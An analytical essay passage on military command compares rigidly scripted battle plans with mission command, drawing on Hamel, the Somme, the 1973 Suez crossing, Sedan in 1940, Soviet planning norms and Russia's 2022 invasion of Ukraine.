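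Lieutenant General John Monash, who commanded the Australian Corps, used a similar method at Hamel on 4 July 1918, with more tanks and aircraft. According to The Strategist's *Hamel* (2018), he compared such a battle to a symphony. He planned for the battle to last 90 minutes, and it took 93, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Remembering the battle of Hamel*. Anzac Portal's *Battle of Hamel 4 July 1918* reports 1,600 German prisoners and about 1,380 Australians and Americans killed or wounded.

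A plan whose parts depended so closely on each other was hard to change. The day before the attack, the American commander, John Pershing, wanted his troops withdrawn. Monash gave up six companies, but said he would have to call off the battle if he lost the other four. The British commander-in-chief let those four stay.

*Shaking General Monash's Pedestal* (Clayton, 2025) disputes Monash's later claim that the battle had gone without a hitch, and calls both the planning and the execution far from perfect. Some shells fell short and killed Australians. At a strongpoint called Pear Trench, the barrage had left the wire uncut and the tanks were late. The plan still succeeded there because the infantry were able to take the strongpoint themselves with light machine guns and grenades.

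Monash could also follow the attack's progress. According to the Australian War Memorial, airmen marked the troops' positions on maps and dropped the maps to motorcyclists, so he knew within minutes how far the troops had advanced. Commanders on the Somme often had to wait hours for such news.

### The first day of the Somme

On 1 July 1916 the British attacked on the Somme after a week's bombardment with about 1.5 million shells. They had drawn up their timetable assuming that the shells would cut the wire and kill or stun the defenders. In many places the shells did neither. There were too few heavy guns for the length of the front, many shells failed to explode, and most of the deep dug-outs survived.

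The guns shifted their fire from one trench to the next at set times, whether or not the infantry had arrived. Officers pinned down in front of the wire could not call the fire back, because shelling had cut the telephone lines and runners seldom got through. At Beaumont-Hamel, British engineers exploded a mine and the heavy guns stopped shelling the German front trench ten minutes before the infantry attacked, which gave the defenders time to get ready.

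Headquarters also kept sending troops into attacks that had already failed. At Beaumont-Hamel, the divisional staff mistook a German flare for a signal of success and ordered more battalions forward. The Newfoundland Regiment attacked soon after nine with about 800 men and lost roughly 700, most within half an hour. Across the whole front, the British lost more than 57,000 men that day, over 19,000 of them killed.

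Coudenys presents the creeping barrage as a response to this failure, but some British divisions already used a version of it that morning. One of them was near Montauban, at the southern end of the line, where the attackers took their objectives. They also followed a timetable, but they had better artillery support and faced weaker opposition. A scripted plan can therefore succeed in one place and fail a few kilometres away, depending on whether its assumptions hold.

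The Canadians made the same mistake a few weeks before Vimy. They planned a raid by 1,700 men on Hill 145 for the end of February 1917, using gas instead of a bombardment, and put it off night after night while they waited for the right wind. Officers in the raiding brigade concluded that the Germans must know about the raid and asked for it to be cancelled. Division and corps headquarters insisted on going ahead. On 1 March the gas drifted along the Canadian lines instead of across to the Germans, and the men ran into intact barbed wire. Nearly 700 became casualties.

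More freedom for platoon leaders would have done little for men already caught at the wire. Both attacks lacked a check before each new wave on whether the conditions for sending it still held, and somebody near the front with the authority to stop it. The raiding brigade's officers had made that check and reached the right answer, but had no power to act on it.

### Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal

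Egypt planned its attack of October 1973 around what its army could do well. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967 and defended the east bank of the Suez Canal with a chain of small forts and a huge sand wall. President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited success that would restart diplomacy, and told his generals to plan within their capabilities. They decided to send five infantry divisions across the canal and stop 12 to 15 kilometres beyond it, where anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect them.

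The sand wall was the main obstacle. To open one gap for tanks, engineers had to shift 1,500 cubic metres of sand. With explosives and a bulldozer, 60 men needed five or six hours, but Israeli tanks might arrive within half an hour. A young officer suggested washing the sand away with pumped water. Five pumps, two of them a more powerful German model, could cut a gap in two hours. The engineers rehearsed on replicas of the wall, and soldiers practised their own small part of the crossing until they could do it by rote. The army kept the date so secret that platoon commanders learned of the war only six hours before it began.

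At 2.05 p.m. on 6 October, some 2,000 guns opened fire. Fifteen minutes later the first 8,000 men set out in 1,000 rubber boats. Each boat carried two engineers, who took it back for the next load. Further waves were to follow every 15 minutes, twelve in all. By HistoryNet's count, about 23,500 men crossed within two hours. They went round the forts and lay in wait with anti-tank missiles for the tanks they knew would rush to the water.

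Bridges took longer. Engineers in the northern sector finished theirs within nine hours, but those in the south needed more than sixteen because the wall there contained clay that resisted the water. *Crossing under Fire* puts the whole force at more than 100,000 troops and 1,000 tanks. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, later wrote that they had all crossed within 24 hours. He had feared thousands of deaths on the first day, but fewer than 300 Egyptians died.

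The Egyptians also missed an opportunity by keeping to the script. Israeli reservists jammed the few roads across Sinai on their way to the front, and one Israeli general thought air attacks on the stalled columns would have been disastrous. But Egypt's air force had other tasks, and the infantry dug in at its planned positions.

On 14 October the army went beyond its scripted plan. Syria, Egypt's ally, was losing in the north, and to relieve the pressure Sadat ordered an advance towards the mountain passes some 50 kilometres from the canal. Shazly and the commanders of both field armies objected. The larger missile batteries took about nine hours to move, so the tanks would soon move beyond their protection, and Israel had had a week to bring up its reserves. The Egyptians lost about 250 tanks that day and the Israelis a few dozen. Egypt had brought armoured reserves over the canal for the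 advance, which left the west bank weaker when Israeli troops crossed to it the following night.

Sadat ordered this departure from the plan over the opposition of the officers who would have to carry it out, so it was not an act of initiative. The lack of a script alone doesn't explain the defeat either. The army had trained for an advance to the passes as a possible second phase, though Sadat and his top commanders had never been serious about it. On the 14th it faced a stronger and better-prepared enemy than on the 6th, without the missile cover on which the first plan had depended. A brigade commander free to choose any route would still have met the same tanks and aircraft.

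### The air tasking order

Modern air forces still work from a timetable called the air tasking order. It usually covers 24 hours and assigns aircraft to missions, with their call signs, targets and timings. A staff called the air operations centre writes it for the commander of all the air forces in a region.

Kikuchi gives the example of a bomber flying from the United States to the Middle East. It needs a tanker to refuel it on the way and a radar aircraft to direct it when it arrives, and these may belong to different commands. If the tanker crew uses its own judgement and goes elsewhere, the bomber may not reach its target. All the crews have to know at least when and where to meet. Pilots still make many decisions within that plan, such as how to respond to an unexpected missile battery.

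A serious weakness of the order is that it usually does not explain what the commander wants to achieve. Kikuchi cites Gene Kamena of the US Air War College, who says this leaves crews with too little guidance if the situation changes. The air operations centre is also a fixed building that a long-range missile could hit. In 2021 the US Air Force adopted mission command and a rule called distributed control, which lets lower headquarters plan and coordinate operations if they lose contact with the centre.

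But a lower headquarters can plan only with the aircraft it has. Frederick Coleman, another writer whom Kikuchi cites, points out that the commander of a single wing will probably lack the mix of aircraft needed for an effective attack. A higher headquarters therefore has to allocate shared aircraft such as tankers. The wing still needs a timetable, although mission orders can set out what it should do if the timetable fails.

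Missile attacks on warships raise a similar problem. Suppose a ship can shoot down eight missiles at once, and three attackers have four missiles each. If all twelve arrive together, four get through, but if each attacker fires when it sees fit, the salvos may arrive separately and the ship can stop every missile. For this reason, the naval writer Dmitry Filipoff thinks few ideas could do as much harm to massed missile fire as mission command.

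### Crane's objection and the replies

Crane thinks that operations timed closely across all the services leave little room for initiative, and that today's American force is less able to bear the casualties that come with greater risk. He warns that Milley's "disciplined disobedience" could be disastrous in such an operation. His model is General William DePuy, who rebuilt US Army doctrine in the 1970s. DePuy had concluded from three wars that soldiers did best with very specific orders. He admired German commanders for staying in constant contact during a fight, rather than for the freedom they supposedly gave subordinates. Crane wants commanders and their staffs to manage events in the same way.

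Two months later, a reply in Over the Horizon (2017), an online military journal, argued that mission command allows synchronisation, since a commander can still choose the degree of control. It added that an enemy able to contest every domain will also interrupt communications, so subordinates will have to decide for themselves at the moments Crane wants to choreograph.

The first part of the reply is correct about the doctrine, but it concedes much of Crane's point. If commanders should control most large operations tightly, calling the result mission command changes little. The second part is a stronger objection to Crane's remedy, because constant management needs constant communication. It applies less to scripts. The gunners at Vimy used a timetable because they could not talk to the infantry, and no enemy could have jammed the timetable. But without communications, nobody can stop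 a script when it goes wrong, as happened on the Somme.

Kikuchi takes up Anthony King's idea of "Mission Command 2.0", in which commanders of equal rank understand one another's tasks well enough to coordinate directly, even if they lose touch with their superior. This fits the earlier two-battalion model, where talking to the neighbour mattered far more than who decided. But the neighbours still need a working link, and coordinating directly does not make up for a lack of tankers.

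Miller, in *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, broadly sides with the sceptics. He cites Jack Watling's description of successful attacks in Ukraine, in which drones survey a sector, then drones and artillery isolate it and wear down the defenders, and only then do tanks and infantry close in. A subordinate who skipped to the last step would lose his force. But Miller accepts that the enemy can jam or fake messages, that no commander can absorb all the information, and that small units fighting in jungle will need to decide for themselves.

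Miller wants soldiers to train in both styles and to switch between them as conditions change. But units have to coordinate the switch. If one battalion still follows the timetable after its neighbour has abandoned it, the neighbour may walk into the first battalion's fire. Troops who may lose contact therefore need to agree beforehand on what ends the timetable, such as a set time or a signal everyone can see.

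## French methodical battle and the collapse of 1940

The French army of 1940 expected to attack in short stages behind a barrage, much as the Canadians had at Vimy. It called this *bataille conduite*, the conducted or methodical battle. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* describes units moving obediently between lines on the map to strict timings. In May 1940 the Germans broke the French front at Sedan, on the river Meuse, and France asked for an armistice five weeks later. Critics of detailed orders often cite this defeat, but the Germans also crossed the river on a detailed order, which weakens the example.

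### An army of reservists

France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War, many of them in its first weeks, in mass attacks without reconnaissance or artillery support. Philippe Pétain took command in 1917 after a failed offensive and mutinies. He let platoons fight in small groups, since no lieutenant could direct a whole platoon by voice, but his rules discouraged the groups from improvising. *Au contact* (Passmore, 2026) traces this compromise through the next two decades. Pétain was also interested in the management theories of Henri Fayol and F. W. Taylor, in which orders pass down the hierarchy and each worker performs a limited task. The army wrote his compromise into its 1921 instruction for large units, along with the principle that artillery conquers ground and infantry occupies it.

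By 1930 France had also cut military service from three years to one, so most of its wartime soldiers would be reservists. In 1925 the army asked eight senior commanders about its small combat groups, and five replied that reserve sergeants and corporals could not lead them. Eugenia Kiesling argues in *Arming against Hitler* (1996) that methodical battle was the doctrine such an army could carry out, and that its generals then persuaded themselves it was also a good one. British commanders had reasoned similarly about the New Army divisions. The planners of the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German border, preferred large underground forts to scattered blockhouses partly to keep the men under their officers' supervision.

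### Attacking in bounds

Robert Doughty, an American officer and historian, reconstructed the system in *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985). An attack ran roughly like this:

1. Senior commanders massed guns and ammunition, chose the objectives and fixed the plan of fire.
2. Infantry and tanks advanced one or two kilometres behind the shells.
3. They halted at an intermediate objective while the gunners shifted to new targets.
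4. After four or five kilometres the attack stopped until the guns had moved forward.

Roncolato (1996) calls the artillery fire a steel shield, which army commanders controlled from far above the fighting.

Suppose each bound is 1,500 metres, the infantry walk at the Vimy pace of 30 metres a minute, and each halt lasts an hour. Three bounds then cover 4.5 kilometres in four and a half hours, including two hours of waiting. Moving the guns and writing the next plan might use up the rest of the day. Tank divisions had to work in a similar way. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, their 1939 manual kept the successive objectives and left most of the supporting artillery outside the division commander's control.

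French reserves were to seal off a breach before counter-attacking. Reports had to go up from regiment to division, corps and army, and permission to use the reserves had to come back down. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, a polemic against present-day American practice, argues that this kind of synchronisation prevents small units from acting faster than their headquarters. Vimy suggests that the wait can be worthwhile, but the French could wait safely only if the enemy also paused. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* explains that they expected a pause because the breakthroughs of 1914–18 had always slowed as the troops tired and supplies fell behind.

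The doctrine was becoming less rigid before the war. A new instruction in 1936 recommended "sudden and brutal action" over minute preparation where the enemy was not well established. Under the infantry manuals of 1938–39, junior officers were expected to think about how to carry out an order, not just apply the regulations. How well officers knew these changes depended on their age and background.

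### The Germans cross on a reused order

Guderian's corps of three panzer (tank) divisions reached the Meuse at Sedan on 12 May. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, who commanded the whole panzer group, told him to cross at four the next afternoon. Guderian asked for another day because much of his artillery was stuck in traffic, but Kleist refused in order to keep the advantage of surprise. But Guderian did get to cross where he wanted. Kleist had wanted a crossing further west, so that the corps would not have to cross the Ardennes Canal as well, but the divisions were already in the wrong place for that and moving them would have taken a day.

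Guderian's chief of staff, Walther Nehring, had one night to write the corps order. According to *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988), a study based on German war diaries, the plan was almost the same as one the staff had played through in a war game at Koblenz, so Nehring changed the dates and times and added what the commanders had just agreed. He issued the order at 8.15 a.m., less than eight hours before the crossing. The troops had rehearsed on the Moselle about eight weeks earlier.

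The order gave each division a sector, a starting time and objectives. Its annexes divided the French bank into target areas and scheduled air attacks on them from eight in the morning until dark, with 910 aircraft assigned to the corps. The 1st Panzer Division in the centre was to have 128 supporting guns, howitzers and mortars, plus rocket launchers, while the divisions on either side had 24 howitzers each.

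Kleist had meanwhile agreed with the air fleet's commander on a different air plan, a single massive bombardment. The general in charge of close air support decided there was no time to change, so his crews flew the continuous attack they had prepared with Guderian. The rehearsed attack worked well, even though it went against a superior's later instruction.

The Marine Corps Association's *Guderian and Synchronization* holds that the crossing does not fit the model of synchronisation. Its argument is more convincing about how the troops crossed than about the plan. Hermann Balck's infantry regiment received its boats, but nobody had told the engineers who were to operate them where to go. Balck had trained his men to use the boats, so they crossed without the engineers. They broke through the main French line by half past eight, and he kept them moving into the night against the advice of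 his battalion commanders.

By midnight the Germans held a bridgehead six kilometres deep. The two outer divisions had got only a few troops across, and Nehring blamed their lack of artillery. Six kilometres in eight hours is slower than the methodical timetable above, although that timetable does not account for resistance. The Germans gained their advantage afterwards by advancing without stopping to prepare a new plan of fire.

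### Twelve hours to a counter-attack

The 55th Infantry Division, which defended Sedan, consisted mostly of older reservists. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* reports that Charles Huntziger, whose Second Army included the division, said on 7 May that he did not believe the Germans would ever attack at Sedan. Even on the morning of 13 May, the corps commander, Pierre-Paul-Charles Grandsard, assured the division's commander, Pierre Lafontaine, that the Germans would need another four to six days to bring up artillery and ammunition.

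The bombing cut the division's telephone lines within half an hour. *WW2 Relevance* recounts that a French artillery battery wrongly reported German tanks that evening at Bulson, a village several kilometres behind the river. The Germans had not yet built a bridge that could carry tanks. Gunners, staffs and infantry fled south, and some did not stop until Reims, 80 kilometres away. The panic mattered so much because of where and when it happened, but Douglas Porch points out in *Defeat and Division* (2022) that panics are common in war and that this one does not prove the French lacked the will to fight.

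Grandsard had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks in reserve. At about seven in the evening he put them under Lafontaine for a counter-attack. Lafontaine wanted firmer orders and spent part of the night trying to reach corps headquarters on roads full of people fleeing. He issued his own order after four in the morning, and the attack began at about half past seven with half the force.

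By then, German tanks had been crossing their only bridge for hours. At 6.30 a.m. on the 14th, air reconnaissance reported French columns approaching. The commander of the 1st Panzer Division sent a tank regiment straight to Bulson without waiting for infantry, and according to Rothbrust it arrived by seven. The regiment drove the French back to the village of Chémery, where German assault engineers helped to stop the French by midday.

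A much stronger French force, General Flavigny's corps, was gathering behind the hills around Stonne, south of Sedan. It had an armoured and a motorised division, and with other units nearby the French could assemble about 300 tanks. Flavigny planned to attack on the 14th, but the start slipped from midday to late afternoon while the tanks refuelled. He then cancelled the attack and ordered the armoured division to spread its tanks in "pockets" along a 12-mile front. Weapons and Warfare considers the planned attack the best chance the French had of stopping Guderian. On the 15th the crews had to reassemble and refuel, and the counter-attack was reduced to an evening raid by one tank battalion. Flavigny had followed the doctrine of sealing a breach before counter-attacking, but blocking every road dispersed the tanks he needed for a concentrated attack.

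| What prompted the action | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| German airmen report French columns, 14 May | A tank regiment reaches Bulson | Half an hour |
| Lafontaine receives the corps reserves, 13 May | Half of them attack | About 12 hours |
| The Germans capture two bridges over the Ardennes Canal, 14 May | Infantry attack westwards beyond the canal | About 3 hours |
| Flavigny's attack falls due, 14 May | One tank battalion attacks | More than a day |

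German clocks ran an hour ahead of French ones, so the intervals are more reliable than the exact times. But the intervals overstate the difference in command speed. The German tanks were already moving and close to Bulson, while Lafontaine's reserves had to come forward through a fleeing division, much of the way on foot. Even so, Lafontaine took some nine hours to issue an order, and crowded roads explain only part of that delay.

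### Guderian turns west

Soon after half past one on 14 May, Guderian asked the 1st Panzer Division's commander and operations officer whether they could turn west at once, although their flank was still open and the French were still attacking. The operations officer reminded him that he had taught them to hit with a fist, not feel around with their fingers. At two o'clock Guderian sent the 1st Panzer Division west, told the 2nd to go the same way, and left the 10th and an infantry regiment to guard the bridgehead.

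Kleist approved by radio that evening, but at half past ten he wanted to halt until infantry had strengthened the bridgehead. Guderian argued with him for half an hour and won. On the night of the 15th the army high command ordered another halt. Guderian threatened to disobey, Kleist supported him, and the high command withdrew the order. The tanks reached the mouth of the Somme on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

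In terms of the break-even test, Guderian was right about the gain but badly underestimated the chance of disaster. He considered the threat to his southern flank minimal, and German intelligence had noticed no important French movement towards the bridgehead. Weapons and Warfare doubts that he would have left so early had he known about the French forces gathering behind Stonne. Balck's regiment had also spent the night far forward without tanks or heavy weapons, and Rothbrust thinks the Germans might have lost the battle if the French had attacked earlier.

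Infantry commanders acting on their own initiative had already endangered the plan on the way to the river. Kleist's staff had reserved certain roads through the Ardennes for the tanks, but infantry commanders who wanted a share of the victory moved onto them. On the night of 10 May, all three of Guderian's divisions had units backed up into Germany. Kleist threatened unauthorised road users with court martial and the severest punishment, which could mean death. Two days later, an infantry division still blocked the leading troops of the neighbouring panzer corps.

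### Doctrine, Belgium or luck

Doughty's *The Breaking Point* (1990) attributes the defeat mainly to French doctrine and slow command. In an earlier article, *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, he noted that each side had about 2,400 tanks in the west. The French had enough tanks but failed to mass them, as when Flavigny spread his out in pockets. This explanation fits the events of 14 and 15 May well, when the French had the means to attack a vulnerable bridgehead but did not use them in time.

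Methodical battle does not explain why the Germans met such weak troops. Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) argues that the Allies had forces good enough to win but expected the main attack in Belgium and failed to test that belief against their intelligence. They sent their best divisions there, including an army that could have served as the main reserve behind Sedan. Germany's intelligence staff had predicted that the French would react slowly, and the German plan relied on that prediction.

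Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2005 in English) questions how much of their success the Germans had planned. He describes a gamble that commanders at the front turned into a rapid victory by improvising, often against the wishes of superiors who wanted to slow down. The traffic jams and Guderian's ignorance of the tanks at Stonne support this account. But luck doesn't explain everything, since Guderian's staff had prepared the crossing in detail. Some bold decisions also came from above, such as Kleist's insistence on attacking on the 13th.

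An article from the French Ministry of Defence goes further and denies that doctrine caused the defeat of 1940. That is hard to accept for the lost counter-attacks, but May's argument makes doctrine a poor explanation for the whole defeat. The Allies' deployment left Sedan weakly defended, and slow French command then helped the Germans turn their crossing of the Meuse into a breakthrough.

The case is good evidence against a system that needs a new detailed plan each time the enemy does something unexpected, but poor evidence against detailed orders in general. Nehring's order covered an operation of a few hours against a river line that the Germans had photographed from the air, and they could continue without another like it. Looser orders on 13 May would not have helped the French much. Lafontaine already had the troops and the task, but he still looked for further instructions.

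French soldiers could use initiative where they had practised it. Passmore found that infantry officers on the Maginot Line formed their own raiding parties and improvised ambushes against German patrols in the winter of 1939–40. But this experience did not prepare whole divisions to act quickly. Charles de Gaulle, the best-known critic of the army's defensive doctrine, led three armoured counter-attacks later in the campaign, which Porch calls improvised and totally ineffective.

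Methodical battle could also succeed on the defensive when the enemy came where the French expected him. At Gembloux in central Belgium, on 14 and 15 May, two of the better French divisions stopped two panzer divisions, largely with well-directed artillery. The French retreated because the front had collapsed further south.

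## Planning by norms: Soviet and Russian command up to the war in Ukraine

Like the French army of 1940, the Soviet army gave its junior officers little freedom, but it tried to make replanning fast. Its battalions learned a limited number of actions, each with a standard method and time, so that a senior commander could quickly combine them into a new plan.

The method rested on the belief that war follows laws, which led Samuels to associate the Soviet army with logistic control. Soviet officers were taught that science could discover these laws, as Marxists thought it had discovered the laws of history. Many officers held advanced degrees in military science.

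### Norms and drills

A norm was a standard of performance expressed as a number. The U.S. Army's *The Soviet Army* (1984), a field manual based largely on Soviet writings, lists many of them. A mixed column of vehicles should travel at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour on roads by day and 15 to 20 by night. A motorised rifle battalion (infantry in armoured carriers) should be able to form up for a march in 10 to 15 minutes, and a reinforced regiment in one to two hours. Other norms covered frontages, supplies and artillery fire. Staffs derived norms from past battles, exercises and war games.

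Troops learned to meet the norms through drill. A battalion approached the enemy in one column, split into company columns and then platoon columns, and spread into a line about 1,000 metres from the enemy's positions. Everyone had practised this so often that commanders could control it with flags, or by moving first and having the others copy them. Platoon leaders in tank battalions could transmit by radio only to request support or in an extreme emergency, and the sergeants who commanded individual tanks had no maps. A platoon sent out on reconnaissance had more freedom.

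Soviet writers constantly praised initiative, but they usually meant finding a correct solution within the norms. Superiors condemned commanders who broke the norms and failed, but might praise those who broke them and won. The written Soviet rule for departing from a plan resembled the American one. Under both, commanders were supposed to follow the letter and spirit of the plan, and to use initiative to accomplish the mission if the plan failed. The two armies differed more over which commanders should use that initiative. The U.S. Army expected little tactical flexibility from Soviet battalions, some from regiments, and more at each level above.

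### Calculating a march

Fastabend (1987), in *Fighting by the Numbers*, took several formulas from a Soviet textbook on tactical calculations. More than half of the textbook's 43 examples concern movement. The time a unit needs to move from one area to another is

T = D/V + Ts + Te

where D is the distance, V the average speed, Ts the time spent in halts and Te the time needed to deploy in the new area. In Fastabend's example, a unit travels 280 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, halts for nine hours in all and takes three hours to deploy:

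T = 280/20 + 9 + 3 = 26 hours.

To be in place by six in the morning, it must leave by four the previous morning.

A staff could check the nine hours against the norms, which called for a halt of 20 to 30 minutes every two or three hours and, on a march of more than a day, one long halt of two to four hours. For 14 hours of driving, the halts add up to about three to seven hours, so the example allows some slack. An error in the speed could use up that slack. At 15 kilometres an hour, the driving takes 18 hours and 40 minutes, and the unit arrives almost five hours late.

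A regiment also has to allow for the length of its column, which could stretch for 30 to 50 kilometres on a single road. At 20 kilometres an hour, the last vehicles would pass a given point one and a half to two and a half hours after the first.

Staffs made similar calculations about fighting. They converted weapons of different quality into standard units and then compared the strength of the two sides, which they called the correlation of forces. In one of Fastabend's examples, a commander has ten days to advance along one of two routes. The enemy has a strength of 450 on the first and 500 on the second. Because of the distance and terrain, the attacker needs a superiority of 2.8 to 1 on the first route but only 2.3 to 1 on the second. The attacker therefore needs about 1,250 units on the first route and 1,150 on the second, although the first is more weakly defended.

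A Soviet commander chose the plan himself, and his staff then tested whether the norms allowed it. Bartles and Grau (2022), in *Russia's View of Mission Command of Battalion Tactical Groups*, describe the same sequence in the modern Russian army, whose staffs do not draw up alternative courses of action as American ones do. This saves time, but the staff have to check a plan that their own superior has already committed himself to.

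Fastabend thought American officers calculated too little, so he was sympathetic to Soviet planning by norms. His best argument is that even the hardest tactical decision includes some questions with definite answers, such as how long a march will take. The formulas for combat are much less reliable than the one for marches, because they depend on the enemy's behaviour as well as on distance and speed.

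### What the system achieved in 1944 and 1945

The Soviets standardised their procedures after the disasters of 1941, which they blamed largely on poor control of troops. They had lost a large part of their trained officer corps and had to keep replacing platoon and company commanders with graduates of short courses, who could learn a drill faster than they could develop judgement.

Norms also helped staffs to concentrate very large forces on time. The U.S. Army describes a Soviet rifle corps that had a front of 22 kilometres but packed 80 to 90 per cent of its force into seven. There it had 27 battalions, 156 tanks and self-propelled guns, and 1,087 towed guns and mortars, about 155 of these guns and mortars per kilometre. It outnumbered the Germans there by four to one in infantry, ten to one in artillery and 17 to one in tanks. That left at most a fifth of the corps to hold the other 15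 kilometres, so the attack depended on hiding the concentration from the Germans.

Fastabend puts the overall Soviet advantage at 1.1 to 1 at Stalingrad and never more than 2.2 to 1 afterwards. The second figure is probably too low, since the historians David Glantz and Jonathan House put the manpower advantage at nearly three to one by the end of 1944. On either estimate, the Soviets had to create their much larger local advantages by deception and careful movement.

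In June and July 1944, Soviet forces destroyed most of the German Army Group Centre in Belarus in about two weeks. The following January they advanced some 500 kilometres from the Vistula to the Oder in about three weeks. In both operations, infantry and artillery broke the front according to a detailed plan, and tank armies then drove through the gaps. The tank commanders had much more freedom and were expected to go round strongpoints and reach objectives far in the rear before German reserves could block the way. The Soviets thus changed the level of control between phases of one operation, as the U.S. Army now recommends.

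The method worked badly when the planners were wrong about the enemy. On 16 April 1945 Zhukov, the victor of Nomonhan, attacked the Seelow Heights east of Berlin. The Germans had pulled most of their men back from the forward trenches, so much of his bombardment hit empty ground. When his infantry stalled, he sent in two tank armies before the infantry had opened a gap, and the tanks jammed the roads. He needed about three days to take the heights.

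Even the successful operations brought heavy losses. Official Soviet figures give about 180,000 dead and missing for the Belarus operation alone. Better junior leaders might have reduced those losses, but the army of 1944 did not have them and could not have trained them in time.

### Ten days to take Ukraine

Russia kept the Soviet planning methods but not the mass army, and it set many of those methods aside when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the invasion plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. One of the authors is a Ukrainian general. The plan allowed ten days for the active phase, according to Militarnyi's summary of the study, *The London-based Royal United Services Institute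 named the lessons*.

RUSI's *Russia's vicious tactics in Ukraine serve only to further expose its weakness* (2022) quotes the study's account of who was to do what. The special services were to eliminate Ukraine's political leaders, and special forces and air-assault troops were to capture power stations, airfields, the central bank and parliament. The Russians planned not to attack power stations and railways because they would need them to occupy the country. The timetable allowed for so little resistance that it was closer to a march calculation than to a battle plan.

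Russia deceived the Ukrainians about where the main attack would come, and according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues it outnumbered them by about 12 to 1 north of Kyiv. But the secrecy also kept Russia's own troops uninformed, and most tactical units received their orders only hours before they crossed the border. Egypt's platoon commanders had little more notice in 1973, but they had rehearsed the canal crossing. The Russian units had no rehearsed plan to follow and knew too little about the operation's purpose to act without one.

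The most urgent step was to capture Hostomel airport, on the north-western edge of Kyiv. On the first morning, helicopters landed a few hundred airborne troops, who were to hold the runway for transport aircraft carrying reinforcements. Ukrainian national guardsmen, many of them conscripts, fought back. Artillery fire and counter-attacks made the runway unusable, so the transports never landed. A Russian column from Belarus reached the airport the next day, too late to take the capital by surprise.

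Other columns backed up on the roads north of Kyiv, where blown bridges, flooded ground and Ukrainian artillery held them up. Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider the plan's lack of any fallback its greatest deficiency. At the end of March, Russia began to withdraw from the region.

Several Russian generals died after going forward to get their troops moving. Encyclopedia Geopolitica's *Forward decision advantage mission command in warfighting and intelligence* (2022) counted at least nine by early May, but such early counts are unreliable. Ukraine reported in March that Andrei Mordvichev had been killed, for example, but he took command of Russia's ground forces in 2025. Going forward can also be good command. Guderian did it at Sedan, and Samuels rates that approach the best of all. The Russians, however, often seem to have gone because their radios worked badly and their subordinates could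 not solve problems without them.

### Bad command or a bad premise?

Many critics blamed Russia's centralised command for its military failures in Ukraine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Roots of Russian Military Dysfunction* (2023) traces these failures to five centuries of autocracy, which left the army with weak sergeants, slow decisions and inaccurate reports from below.

*An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022), a US Army study, gives more weight to a political decision. By calling the invasion a "special military operation", Russia's leaders placed it below the level of war in Russian military theory, which the study says almost certainly changed the General Staff's planning. The staff had worked out how to begin a major war, including how to destroy the enemy's air defences and command system, but did not apply those ideas. A Soviet staff would have wanted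 a much larger force for a country of Ukraine's size, and would have planned for it to fight, so the failure at Kyiv did not come from following the Soviet method too closely.

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would more freedom for subordinates have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-day timetable that assumed little resistance | Political premise | Hardly |
| No full opening campaign against air defences | Political premise | No |
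| Units that learned of the invasion hours beforehand | Secrecy | Only if they had also known the purpose |
| No fallback when Hostomel failed | Premise and central planning | Somewhat |
| Failed attacks repeated in the same place | Command system | Yes |

CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* adds poor logistics and low readiness, which neither style of command would have cured.

Later battles are a better test of the command system, because by then nobody could expect Ukraine to give in. In May 2022 Russian troops kept trying to cross the Siverskyi Donets river near Bilohorivka after Ukrainian artillery had found their crossing points, and they lost dozens of vehicles. Early in 2023 armoured columns at Vuhledar kept driving into the same minefields. A local commander with the authority to stop could have saved many men at both places. But norms work well for moves made on a schedule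 and over known routes, such as the withdrawal from Kherson in November 2022, when Russia pulled tens of thousands of troops back across the Dnipro with few losses.

In an article quoted by the NATO Defense College, Russian officers also complain that many tactical commanders lack the courage "to move away from the template" when the situation demands it. They add that the manuals were never meant as dogma.

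### How Russia adapted

In *Meatgrinder* (2023), a later RUSI study, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds found that Russia had largely stopped using uniform battalion groups and had divided its infantry by function into line, assault, specialised and disposable troops. Disposable troops advanced in small groups and drew fire, which showed the better-trained assault troops where to attack. That summer the Russian army held its prepared lines in southern Ukraine against a Ukrainian counter-offensive. It had months to lay mines and plan its fire, and the Ukrainians attacked roughly where it expected.

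By 2025 drones caused such heavy losses in larger attacks that Russia often sent groups of two to four soldiers, on foot or on motorcycles, to try to slip between Ukrainian positions and gather behind them. Command is often still centralised, even though the groups are small and scattered. The soldiers may know little more than a route and a place to reach, while a commander watching through a drone tells them where to go next.

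Before the invasion, Donnelly, Ryan and colleagues taught American officers about Russian doctrine, and their students planned an imaginary attack on Ukraine. In *How Russia Fights* (2025), they report that the course held up "quite well" against the real war, though with some surprises. They were assessing their own course, but they had also followed the war almost daily for more than two years.

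Official Russian interest in initiative is weak evidence of change, because Soviet writers were already asking for it in the 1980s. According to the Government of Canada's *Urban Combat and Small Unit Urban Tactics*, Russian writers on city fighting in Ukraine want commanders to prepare in detail but also to show initiative and use non-standard approaches.

False reports have also persisted. In November 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told President Vladimir Putin that Russian troops had taken the city of Kupiansk. Three weeks later Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, filmed himself at the entrance to the city. A headquarters that uses such reports to calculate the correlation of forces will get a wrong result, however precise the calculation.

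### Does Ukraine practise mission command?

Many Western writers credited Ukraine's early successes to mission command. Lariviere (2023) wrote in *The Unchanging Nature of Russian Combat Methods* that small-unit leaders trained by NATO were "running circles around Russian forces". Western instructors had worked with Ukrainian troops since 2015. In the first weeks of the invasion, local commanders and volunteers often acted without orders, partly because nobody had time to issue them.

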